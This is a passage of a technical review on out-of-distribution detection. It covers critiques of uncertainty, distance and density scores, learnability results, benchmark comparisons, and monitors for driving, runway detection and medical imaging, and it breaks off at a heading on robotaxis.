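The two sides would expect different results from this experiment. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on orbits round stars of different masses, varying the amount of data and the context. They rank the networks only by how well they predict held-out orbits, because no other criterion is available when the physics is unknown. Then they give each network a few examples of tasks where fitting an ellipse to past positions doesn't help, such as predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine or a planet between two stars. If prediction produces the underlying variable, the networks that predict held-out orbits best should also learn these tasks fastest. If it doesn't, networks can keep getting better at predicting ordinary orbits without improving on the new tasks.

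Researchers could also test whether a network uses the force by altering the internal numbers from which a probe reads it. If the predicted path then bends more sharply towards the star, the network relies on those numbers.

The law should be invented, such as a force proportional to 1/r^2.5, so that no network has been trained on descriptions of it. This would suit language models better than old books do, because a misdated journal can't leak an invented law. A second team that doesn't know the law should then try to recover it from the best network, so that the search doesn't benefit from knowing what to look for.

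A version with pictures would be closer to what a car needs. *NewtPhys* (2026) tests ten vision models, including CLIP, on predicting the direction of gravity and the size of the gravitational force on each object in a scene. The floor and walls can reveal the direction even if the camera is tilted. The size of the force depends on the object's mass, which a picture shows only indirectly. The benchmark also tests whether models can predict where objects collide, so researchers could check whether the models that predict forces better also predict collisions better.

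All of these tests concern quantities that vary in the training data. To test one that doesn't, as in the first frost example, researchers could train the networks on orbits around stars of one mass, then test them on a star twice as massive. Every network should fail at first, so it would be more useful to measure how much new data each one needs to predict accurately again. Three positions are enough for a network that treats the strength of the star's pull as a variable, but one that has built the old value into its calculations may need thousands of new orbits.

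## Can a model tell from its own features that an input is new?

The networks trained on orbits and board games mainly kept the information they needed to predict the next position or move. Most novelty detectors use the features of a network trained in a similar way, usually to sort pictures into known classes. Critics doubt that these features will respond to an object the network never had to distinguish from anything else. Defenders reply that a network trained to separate a thousand classes computes so many features that a new object will usually affect some of them, and they cite benchmark results in support.

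In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case that neither uncertainty scores nor distance scores estimate what the user wants to know, which is the chance that an input came from a different source. An uncertainty score, such as the top probability, measures how hard it is to choose between the classes the network has learned. If a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and receives a picture of an aeroplane, it will be confident if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates dogs from cats. A photograph of a cat sitting beside a dog makes the choice hard, although nothing in it is new. A distance score measures whether the features have unusual values, but the features that separate cats from dogs may have ordinary values for an aeroplane.

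### Confident errors and uncertain familiar pictures

To demonstrate the problem with distance, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries. It classified 95% of held-out pictures correctly. They then showed it pictures of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and lorries, labelled dogs as lorries about as confidently as it labelled real lorries.

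These examples favour the critics, because a network with two or three classes needs few features. Networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide better evidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them on three collections of new pictures: close-ups of textures, photographs of wild species, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the top-probability score also accepted 66.5% of the new ones on average. A random score would have accepted 95%, so the top-probability score detected some of the new pictures but missed most of them. Energy and two other scores based on the network's outputs accepted over 60%. On striped textures, all of these scores did about as badly as guessing.

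Some pictures of familiar objects were also hard to distinguish from new inputs. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, each of which is an ImageNet class, so a good network should not assign high confidence to any one label. When Li and colleagues tested how well such pictures could be distinguished from those in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

They found similar failures with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. When its uncertainty scores were used to detect new inputs, about 95% of sentence pairs based on picture captions passed as familiar, the same as guessing, as did 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering collection. The caption result is less worrying than it looks because those pairs have the same three possible answers as the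 training data, so the model may have been confident and right.

### Missing features and drowned features

A detector can fail because the network has no feature that responds to what is new, or because it has one but the detector's score gives it too little weight. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and new pictures. A detector in real use couldn't be trained this way, because it wouldn't have examples of the new inputs in advance. Even this classifier made errors on the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues attribute them to missing features.

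They overstate the result when they call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the same features. Suppose familiar pictures have values near −1 or +1 on some feature, and new ones have values near 0. No single cut-off separates the two groups, so a linear classifier fails, but the distance to the nearest familiar example separates them perfectly. This is less likely to matter with hundreds of features, but the linear classifier still gives only an estimate of the limit.

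The second cause, a feature that exists but is masked by the others, can have a large effect. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar pictures then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A new object that is ordinary in 99 features and three standard deviations from the average in the remaining one would score about 108, less than one standard deviation above average. On that one feature alone, it would be more extreme than 99.7% of familiar pictures.

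When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that were best for detecting a given kind of novelty, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and wild species, so a developer can't choose the right directions without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

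### Bigger networks, combined scores and practice outliers

Larger networks trained on more data detect more new inputs. With the largest output as the score, ResNet-50 accepted 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD as familiar, while DINOv2, a much larger network that learned its features from unlabelled internet-scale data, accepted 44.8%. Li and colleagues estimate that missing features still lowered DINOv2's performance on this test by over 5%. In a separate comparison of 54 networks, those first trained on ImageNet-21K, a bigger collection, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. But ImageNet-OOD's pictures come from that collection, so the supposedly new objects were not new to those networks.

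Scores that combine outputs and features, such as ViM, worked well on textures but did not consistently beat simpler scores elsewhere. If a network gives an image of a dog the same features as an image of a cat, it also gives them the same outputs, because it computes outputs from features. A score that combines the two therefore can't distinguish the images.

Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. It improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known classes, such as noisy or blurred ones, which is a serious problem for a camera that has to work in fog. Giving the network an extra class for "anything else" had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and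 porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like the known classes.

Some developers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. Disagreement measures how far the training data leave the answer open. As familiar training data are added, the networks should come to agree, even on pictures unlike any in training. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a simple classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and lorries, which got worse at detecting novelty as its training set grew. With an unlimited supply of familiar pictures, the networks would no longer disagree, so the detector could not identify new objects.

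### Density models favour simple pictures

Density models don't depend on features learned for classification, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per number, roughly the storage needed for each number that encodes a picture, using a code designed for the training data. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so a good detector should need more bits for new pictures than for familiar ones.

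| Training pictures | Test pictures | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.057 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 1.262 |

A house-number picture contains 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value between the first two rows comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of density model also gave a higher density to the house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers did not give a higher density to animals and vehicles.

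One explanation, which *Resultant* (2024) includes in its overview, splits the cost into two parts. If Q is the source of the test pictures and P is the model, then

average bits = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The entropy H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to encode data from Q with a perfect model, so it is low for simple pictures. KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits needed when the wrong model is used. Encoding house numbers takes 2.057 bits with a model trained on them, and the wrong model adds only about 0.33. It would have had to add over 1.4 bits for house numbers to look less likely than animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also notes that the failure occurs particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data.

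These models give house numbers a high density, yet never produce one when they generate pictures. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by pointing out that probability is density multiplied by volume. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a model spreads 99.9% of its probability over a thin sheet measuring 1 by 1 by 0.0001, and puts the other 0.1% in a thread measuring 1 by 0.0001 by 0.0001. The density is about 10,000 in the sheet and 100,000 in the thread, but the model generates a point from the thread only about once in a thousand tries. Simple pictures, such as house numbers, vary in fewer ways, so they can occupy a region like the thread.

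Their remedy is to estimate the number of dimensions around each input and accept the input only if both that number and the density are high. They also cite earlier findings that one family of density models responds mainly to how neighbouring pixels relate, which would explain why these models sometimes assign high density to a thin region containing pictures of a kind they never saw. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, instead attributed the high density to the single bell curve from which such models start. Using several bell curves lowered the density of the new pictures in both pairs of image collections they tested.

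Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each input before measuring its density, and disturbs it more if it is less similar to a stored set of familiar examples. Familiar inputs then received higher densities than unfamiliar ones, as expected. This happened even when the density model received noise instead of the picture, which suggests that much of the detection came from the comparison with stored examples.

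Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model would be the wrong tool. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is new are

P(new|x) / P(familiar|x) = [p(x|new) / p(x|familiar)] × [P(new) / P(familiar)]

A density model estimates only p(x|familiar). In a simple example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model is centred on 0 and gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred on −10 gives 0.92, because it scores larger numbers as stranger. If the new inputs were centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would give 0.08. No density model is best in both cases, so choosing one requires knowledge about the new inputs that the familiar data don't contain.

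### What the learnability theorems allow

The critics' examples don't show whether a better detector could work. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some training method, given only familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best detector in a chosen family as the number of examples grows. The method must do this in every world under consideration, at a rate that doesn't depend on the world.

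Detecting new inputs isn't learnable if they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose wet asphalt is familiar, black ice is new, and some pictures of the two are identical. A detector can avoid all errors on asphalt by accepting everything, or all errors on ice by flagging everything, but it can't do both. The best compromise depends on how common ice is, which can't be estimated from training data that contain no ice.

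Even when new inputs never overlap with familiar ones, a model may be unable to learn to detect them. Fang and colleagues proved that a large enough fully connected network can learn to detect every kind of non-overlapping novelty if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are too many possible pictures for the result to help in practice. The number of possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels has 7,399 digits, and a learner that can assume nothing about how they relate would probably have to see a large share of the familiar ones.

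Fang and colleagues' most general condition covers a finite number of possible training distributions, with inputs that stay within fixed bounds. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each training distribution and any small tolerance ε, one detector in the family comes within ε of the family's lowest achievable error on familiar inputs and also on new inputs, for every kind of novelty that might accompany that training distribution. The more kinds of novelty are possible, the harder it is for a single detector to meet this condition. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

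Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the unknown distribution. They showed that even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when familiar and new inputs don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But it becomes learnable if new inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from familiar ones. The learner accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never misses a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

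The nearest-neighbour detector works on much the same principle, and Fang and colleagues proved that it succeeds under similar conditions. They regard detecting new inputs that resemble familiar ones as an open question.

These positive results apply to distances in the space the detector uses. In the features of the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, dogs and cats were barely separated. Raw pixels preserve the differences, but filling the familiar region may take impractically many examples. If neighbouring examples must be within a tenth of the range of each other in each dimension, covering one dimension takes about 10 examples and covering ten dimensions takes about 10 billion. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties that the general theorems don't assume.

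### Ten years of benchmark results

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that fixes which pictures count as familiar and which as new. It separates near novelty, such as unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones, from far novelty, such as textures. Pasarkar and Dieng tested their Vendi novelty score and 11 other detectors on it in 2026. The table gives averages over three networks trained on ImageNet, with two collections of near-novelty pictures and three of far-novelty pictures.

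| Detector | AUROC, near novelty | AUROC, far novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability (2016) | 0.754 | 0.859 |
| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 0.670 | 0.872 |
| AdaScale (2025) | 0.771 | 0.915 |
| RMDS++, a refined Mahalanobis distance (2025) | 0.793 | 0.918 |
| Vendi novelty score (2026) | 0.807 | 0.937 |

The defenders have a good case for far novelty. The share of pairs in which the detectors rated the familiar picture stranger than the new one fell from 14% to 6%, although all the detectors used the same three networks. The networks' features evidently contained information about novelty that the 2016 method did not use. For near novelty, the share fell only from 25% to 19%.

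Detection has hardly improved on some of the closest pairs of datasets. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are both collections of small photographs, but their classes differ. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 was new, the top-probability score from 2016 reached 0.785, and the best of the 12 detectors reached 0.794.

The best detector also depends on the network. SCALE, a 2023 method that adjusts a network's internal values, beat the Vendi novelty score on ResNet-50. But averaged over all three networks and all five collections, it scored 0.767, lower than the top-probability score's 0.817. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that different situations need different detectors.

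Combining scores worked somewhat better here than the critics' experiments would suggest. When Pasarkar and Dieng weighted RMDS++ by the network's class probabilities, its average rose from 0.868 to 0.883 on ImageNet but fell slightly on CIFAR-10. The combination beat their own method on one of the three ImageNet networks.

The Vendi novelty score reached 0.920 on textures overall, but Pasarkar and Dieng don't report stripes separately, so it may still do badly on stripes, where the output scores failed. They also compared their own method with its rivals, on test collections that had been public for years. They chose its settings using random noise instead of the test pictures. But researchers are more likely to publish a design that does well on the standard collections, so published designs may work better on those collections than on new inputs in general.

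### Choosing the novelty after the detector

In a fairer test, the detector's designers would submit the final network, score and threshold before a second team chose the kinds of novelty. That team could draw them at random from a long list of objects, materials, weather and camera faults, so that neither side could pick convenient cases. It would have to check that the network's training pictures didn't contain them, which is difficult for networks trained on the internet. It would also report results for each kind separately, along with false alarms on harmless changes such as a new camera. If the 2026 detectors did about as well on this test as they do on OpenOOD, there would be much less reason to worry that they merely suit the benchmark.

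For each kind of novelty that a detector missed, the team could then train a flexible classifier on the network's features, using labelled examples of that kind. If the classifier found the new pictures easily, the features contained the information needed to identify them, and a better score might have caught them. If it failed even with many examples, the features probably lacked that information, and the network would need different training.

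Researchers could run the same test on frost with two networks, one trained only to find lane markings and the other trained on a broad collection of captioned pictures, none of which show frost. If only the broad network's features separated frosty roads from dry ones, the fault would lie in the narrow training task, and developers could correct it before anyone had photographed a frosty road.

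## How well novelty detection works in driving, landing and medical imaging

In OpenOOD and similar benchmarks, a detector gives one score to a whole picture, and the new object usually fills much of it. On a road, the new object may be an exhaust pipe 80 m ahead, surrounded by familiar asphalt, cars and trees. Suppose the pipe covers 900 of the picture's 2 million pixels. If familiar pixels have an average strangeness score of 1 and the pipe's pixels average 10, the pipe raises the average for the whole picture from 1 to only 1.004. A passing cloud would probably change it more. A useful monitor therefore has to locate a strange object as well as detect it.

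### Why object detectors overlook unknown objects

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "car". It learns from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects from a fixed list, and training treats everything else as background. If a training picture shows a mattress on the road and "mattress" isn't on the list, training counts any box around the mattress as an error. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that such a detector learns not to detect objects outside its list. Most novelty detectors for this task score only the boxes, so they miss any object without a box, whatever scoring formula they use.

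Segmentation methods avoid this gap because they score every pixel. In the public benchmarks Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021), people marked the pixels of unfamiliar objects in street pictures, and a method does well if it gives those pixels higher scores than the rest. But the software that plans a car's path needs information about objects, and 1,000 unfamiliar pixels could be one mattress or a row of bottles. A newer benchmark, OoDIS, therefore tests whether a method finds each object separately. It uses pictures from Fishyscapes and from the two parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly. RoadObstacle shows small objects on the road ahead, and RoadAnomaly has pictures from the web with stranger contents, such as a flock of sheep.

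On OoDIS, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a set threshold. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a bottle is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and the detector's box is the right size but 2 pixels too far left, the boxes share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.75. Average precision is the share of correct boxes, averaged as less confident boxes are added to the most confident ones. The benchmark's main score is the mean of average precision over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

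### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

Ilyas and colleagues adapted outlier exposure to this problem by training a detector on examples of unknown objects. ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 kinds of thing that are unusual in a street, such as animals and household items. An image generator painted them into photographs of real streets, either over an existing object or on an empty stretch of road. Another program checked each result. When the generator had painted another car instead of, for example, a penguin, the researchers restored the original picture so that the detector wouldn't learn to treat some cars as unknown objects. The main training set had 10,702 pictures, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 painted ones. All the painted objects shared one extra class, so the detector learned to draw boxes around them as it does around cars.

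The table gives average precision for a version built on Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector. The best earlier method gave the same detector a set of text prompts but no painted objects.

| Test pictures | Best earlier method | With painted objects | With painted objects, counting any overlap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 48.5% | 55.6% | 85.1% |
| RoadAnomaly | 22.7% | 29.4% | 37.3% |
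| Fishyscapes | 22.7% | 39.2% | 55.8% |

According to Ilyas and colleagues, their method has the best results so far on all three sets. The low figures for RoadAnomaly are probably due to its unusual viewpoints and groups of animals, since no training picture contained more than three painted objects.

A detector with a fixed list of classes benefited even more. After training with painted objects, it found 474 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle. Without them, the same kind of detector found 142, even when a box of any class counted as a find. VOS, a 2022 method that creates artificial unknown examples in the detector's features instead of in the image, found 16. VOS changes how the detector labels a box, but doesn't teach it to draw boxes around things it used to ignore.

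False alarms remained common. The detector that found 474 obstacles also drew 471 wrong boxes. On RoadAnomaly it found 419 of 731 objects and drew 1,222 wrong boxes, about three for each correct one. People chose these pictures because they contain unusual objects. On ordinary roads, where such objects are rare, nearly all the boxes it drew for unknown objects would probably be wrong.

Of the 90 kinds of painted object, 20 also appear in the test pictures, so the detector might only have learned to spot those. When the researchers removed those 20 kinds and trained again, the fixed-list detector lost at most 1.5 points. The Grounding DINO version lost 3.6 points on another set of road obstacles, but it lost 4.1 points on that set when the researchers instead removed 20 kinds that appear in none of the tests. The variety of painted objects therefore seems to matter more than whether they match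 the test objects, which is good evidence that the detector learned something general about objects that don't belong on a road. Because all the painted examples were objects, the result gives no reason to expect the detector to flag frost.

The training also made the fixed-list detector slightly worse at finding known objects. Average precision for bicycles fell from 35.8% to 32.3%, probably in part because bicycles were rare and the generator had painted over some of them.

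### Unknown objects in lidar data

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of a picture. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, used language to decide whether an object in such a cloud is new. They left an existing lidar detector unchanged and took its features for each object it found. A small added network turns these features into a vector v that is comparable with CLIP's vectors for text. During training, the vector for a pedestrian moves closer to the one for the sentence "This object is a pedestrian" and away from those for other classes. In use, the system compares v with the sentence tᵢ for each known class and calculates

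familiarity = ‖v‖ × maxᵢ cos(v, tᵢ)

The method treats an object with a low value as unknown. It needs no examples of unknown objects, and it can store the sentences' vectors in advance, so the car doesn't have to run CLIP.

The researchers tested the method on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes, with nine kinds of object kept out of training. With two versions of the lidar detector, its AUROC was 0.90 and 0.91, slightly above the 0.89 and 0.90 for the simple top-probability score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known objects, the new method wrongly accepted 37% and 39% of unknown ones, compared with 45% and 46% for the top-probability score. An earlier method from the same group, which trains on known objects stretched or shrunk to odd sizes, did just as well with one version of the detector but wrongly accepted 67% of unknown objects with the other.

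The AUROC was 0.90, but the area under the precision-recall curve for unknown objects, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are real, was only 0.22 and 0.25. AUROC does not account for how rare unknown objects are. If 10 of 1,000 objects were unknown, the method would catch about 6 of them at the 95% threshold and also flag about 50 known ones, so only about one alarm in nine would be real. The method also scores only objects that the lidar detector has already found. If that detector treats a deer as background, the method has no object to compare with the sentences.

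### Predicting when a detector misses a person

A detector can also miss a pedestrian who isn't unusual, such as somebody half hidden behind a parked car. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict such misses directly. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 64,115 photographs of people and labelled a photograph "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. Their monitor condenses YOLOv8's internal features and those of DINO, a general vision network trained on unlabelled pictures, into two lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. Training makes the angle small for safe pictures and large for unsafe ones. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to right angles to each other, so a picture from which neither network extracts meaningful features should also trigger a warning.

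The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of safe images. On 2,693 new images, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall, but 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. Filtering with nearest-neighbour and ViM scores, which measure unfamiliarity, raised the figure only to 65.1% and 65.5%. The comparison is a little unfair because those methods learned only from safe images, while the monitor also learned from failures. But a simple network trained on the same failures, using only DINO's features, reached just 69.1%. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier lowered the monitor's result from 84.5% to 83.7%, so most of the gain came from combining both networks' features and training on failures.

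The monitor did much worse on new kinds of picture. Across six collections, which included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, YOLOv8 found an average of 29.1% of the people without the monitor and 34.2% in the pictures the monitor accepted. It therefore missed about two thirds of the people in pictures that the monitor had classed as safe. In bad weather, which matters most for driving, the share it found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds of picture as well, but its own results contradict this. A monitor that learns from past failures has its own training distribution, and new conditions can cause failures unlike those it has learned to predict.

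### Three kinds of monitor for landing

Dario and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of monitor, and tested them on software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

The aircraft is inside the operational design domain only if it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4° to either side of the approach path, and tilted sideways by no more than 10°. A monitor can check these limits from the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, without analysing the image.

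An aircraft within those limits can still take a picture unlike the training pictures. Dario and colleagues call such a picture OOD input. Their OOD monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects a picture if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures.

The software can also be wrong about an ordinary picture. To detect such errors, an error monitor compares the model's internal features with those recorded when the model was right. By this definition, energy scores, Mahalanobis distances and most other novelty detectors are error monitors, because they use the model's own features or outputs. If one of them raises an alarm, engineers can't tell whether the picture was strange or the model misread a normal one. The fix depends on the cause, since a strange picture may call for more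 training data, while an aircraft outside its limits needs to approach the runway differently.

The operational design domain also required clear daylight, but the data didn't record the weather, so the monitor that checked position and attitude couldn't rule out fog.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. Without a monitor, the model made an error on 20.2% of the pictures. The table gives results per 1,000 pictures.

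| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Unfamiliar picture | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Model's internal features | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because together they catch almost as many errors as the sum of their separate counts. But they also reject 408 pictures in every 1,000, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors do. The software still makes errors on 105 of the 592 pictures they accept, or 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Of the pictures rejected by the monitor of internal features, 38% had errors, while the share for each of the other two monitors was about 22%, barely better than chance. Some of the 159 correct answers that the domain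 monitor rejected are no real loss, because nobody should rely on the software outside its limits, even when it happens to be right.

The picture monitor was much more useful when the researchers damaged the pictures. With heavy noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures, and the picture monitor rejected them all. The monitor of internal features caught only about one in 17 of these errors, perhaps because the noise had disrupted the features it relies on. But the picture monitor also rejected almost every picture with light noise, although the model was right about 68% of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

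### Medical images and hazards outside the task

A novelty score for a medical image can be higher for a harmless change than for a rare tumour. A new scanner may change the brightness and grain of the whole image without affecting the diagnosis, while the tumour may change only a small patch. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on images from three medical fields and found that results from benchmarks of ordinary photographs did not carry over, so a hospital can't assume that the best detector for photographs will also be the best for its scans.

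A model may also fail to report a hazard even when it has the information it needs. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a nodule (a small lump in the lung) and a life-threatening condition, such as trapped air compressing the lung. When told to report all significant findings, four language models mentioned the life-threatening condition almost every time. When told to assess the nodule in detail, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening condition in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

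Shin also placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and told the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but reported it in nearly every case when told to describe everything. People make similar mistakes. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan.

This differs from the failure of a lidar detector that treats a deer as background. That detector has no output for the deer, so a broader question wouldn't help. Shin's models reported the same finding from the same input when given a broader instruction, so the narrow task had suppressed the report. In the written cases, the input described the danger in words, so the models didn't have to recognise it in an image. A novelty detector would probably not help Shin's models, since trapped air in the chest is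 a well-known emergency and the input need not look unfamiliar.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 83% to 96% of cases despite a narrow instruction, while GPT-5 never did. However, only nine usable pairs of GPT-5's answers remained for the ordinary nodule instruction. When a second model checked each narrow report for omissions, it restored the missing finding in all 24 cases that Shin tested, but it also raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 cases with nothing dangerous to report. The cases were short and artificial, language models judged the answers, and two of the twelve chest images were not X-rays, so the exact percentages may not hold in a hospital. Still, the effect of narrow instructions was large and appeared with both text and images.

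### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that never misses a hazard can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose cars record a million scenes, 100 of which contain an unknown hazard, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar scenes. The other 5% of the 999,900 familiar scenes cause 49,995 false alarms. If the detector catches all 100 hazards, 100 of its 50,095 alarms are real, or about 1 in 500. If it catches only 63, in line with the better lidar result, about 1 alarm in 800 is real.

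In general, if π is the share of scenes with a hazard, t the share of hazards that the detector catches, and f the share of familiar scenes that set it off, then

share of alarms that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is 1 in 10,000. Even if the detector caught everything, f would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

Slowing down can be worthwhile even when only 1 alarm in 500 is real, because a needless slowdown does far less harm than a collision. But a car that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly for most of the journey, and a radiologist who finds nothing in 499 of every 500 flagged scans will probably stop looking at them closely.

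### What tracking over time and a second sensor can change

A car can check several pictures before it responds. If it responds only to three alarms in a row, and false alarms in successive pictures are independent, a familiar scene has a 0.05³ chance of triggering a response. A million scenes then cause about 125 false responses instead of 49,995. If the detector notices a real hazard in 80% of pictures, the car responds to 0.8³ of the 100 hazards, or about 51, and nearly three in ten of its responses are to real hazards. The two extra pictures take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

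However, false alarms in successive pictures are rarely independent. A reflection in a puddle that looks strange in one picture will probably look strange in the next. If each alarm in a familiar scene has an 80% chance of recurring in the following picture, about 32,000 false alarms remain, and at most 1 alarm in 320 is real. Tracking also helps in a way that doesn't require independent alarms, because objects look bigger as the car approaches. At half the distance, the exhaust pipe covers four times as many pixels.

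Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, accumulate evidence over longer periods. Their monitor watches a model that predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and compares each prediction with what the vehicle then does. In ordinary traffic, calm stretches with small errors alternate with complicated ones where the errors are large, so a single large error isn't suspicious. The monitor therefore examines pairs of successive errors, in blocks of 50 errors. For each block it measures the distance D between the pattern of these pairs and the pattern in familiar traffic, and updates a running total:

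W_new = max(0, W_old + D − ζ)

The constant ζ allows for ordinary variation, and an alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold b. With ζ at 0.05 and b at 0.45, one odd block with D = 0.25 raises W from 0 to 0.20. Each ordinary block with D = 0.03 then lowers W by 0.02. But if conditions have changed permanently and D stays at 0.15, W rises from 0 by 0.10 per block and sets off the alarm at the fifth block.

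The paper's guarantees show why accumulating evidence is so effective. As b rises, the upper limit on the average delay grows in proportion to b, while the lower limit on the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially. For example, if five extra blocks of delay make the lower limit ten times longer, ten extra blocks make it a hundred times longer.

On recorded traffic, the monitor's AUROC was 0.93 for motorways, 0.89 for mixed city streets and 0.84 for dense traffic in Beijing. The best competing method scored 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77. At similar false-alarm rates, the new monitor also reacted 15% to 35% sooner than competing methods. But Guo and Su created the unfamiliar cases by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which raised the average prediction error from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. They present the shifts as a stand-in for snow, faulty sensors and similar hazards, none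 of which they tested directly. The monitor also can't measure an error until the other vehicle has moved, so it can't warn before the predictions start to go wrong.

A second sensor can reduce false alarms without delaying the car's response. Suppose a camera and a lidar each raise a false alarm in 5% of familiar scenes, independently, and each notice 80% of hazards. In a million scenes with 100 hazards, a car that responds only when both raise an alarm catches 64 hazards and has about 2,500 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 40 is real. If it responds to either one, it catches 96 hazards but has about 97,500 false alarms. The sensors' errors may not be independent in practice, because heavy rain can disturb both at once.

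The greatest benefit comes from a sensor that measures something the other sensors cannot. A lidar can detect that something half a metre high is standing in the lane, whether or not any model has a class for it, so the car can brake for many unknown obstacles without a novelty alarm. A thermometer can help with frost, which has almost no height. If all 100 hazards are icy roads and only 2% of the million scenes are cold enough for ice, the car can ignore frost alarms in the other 98%. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms, and up to 1 alarm in 11 is real.

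## What robotaxis did when the situation changed

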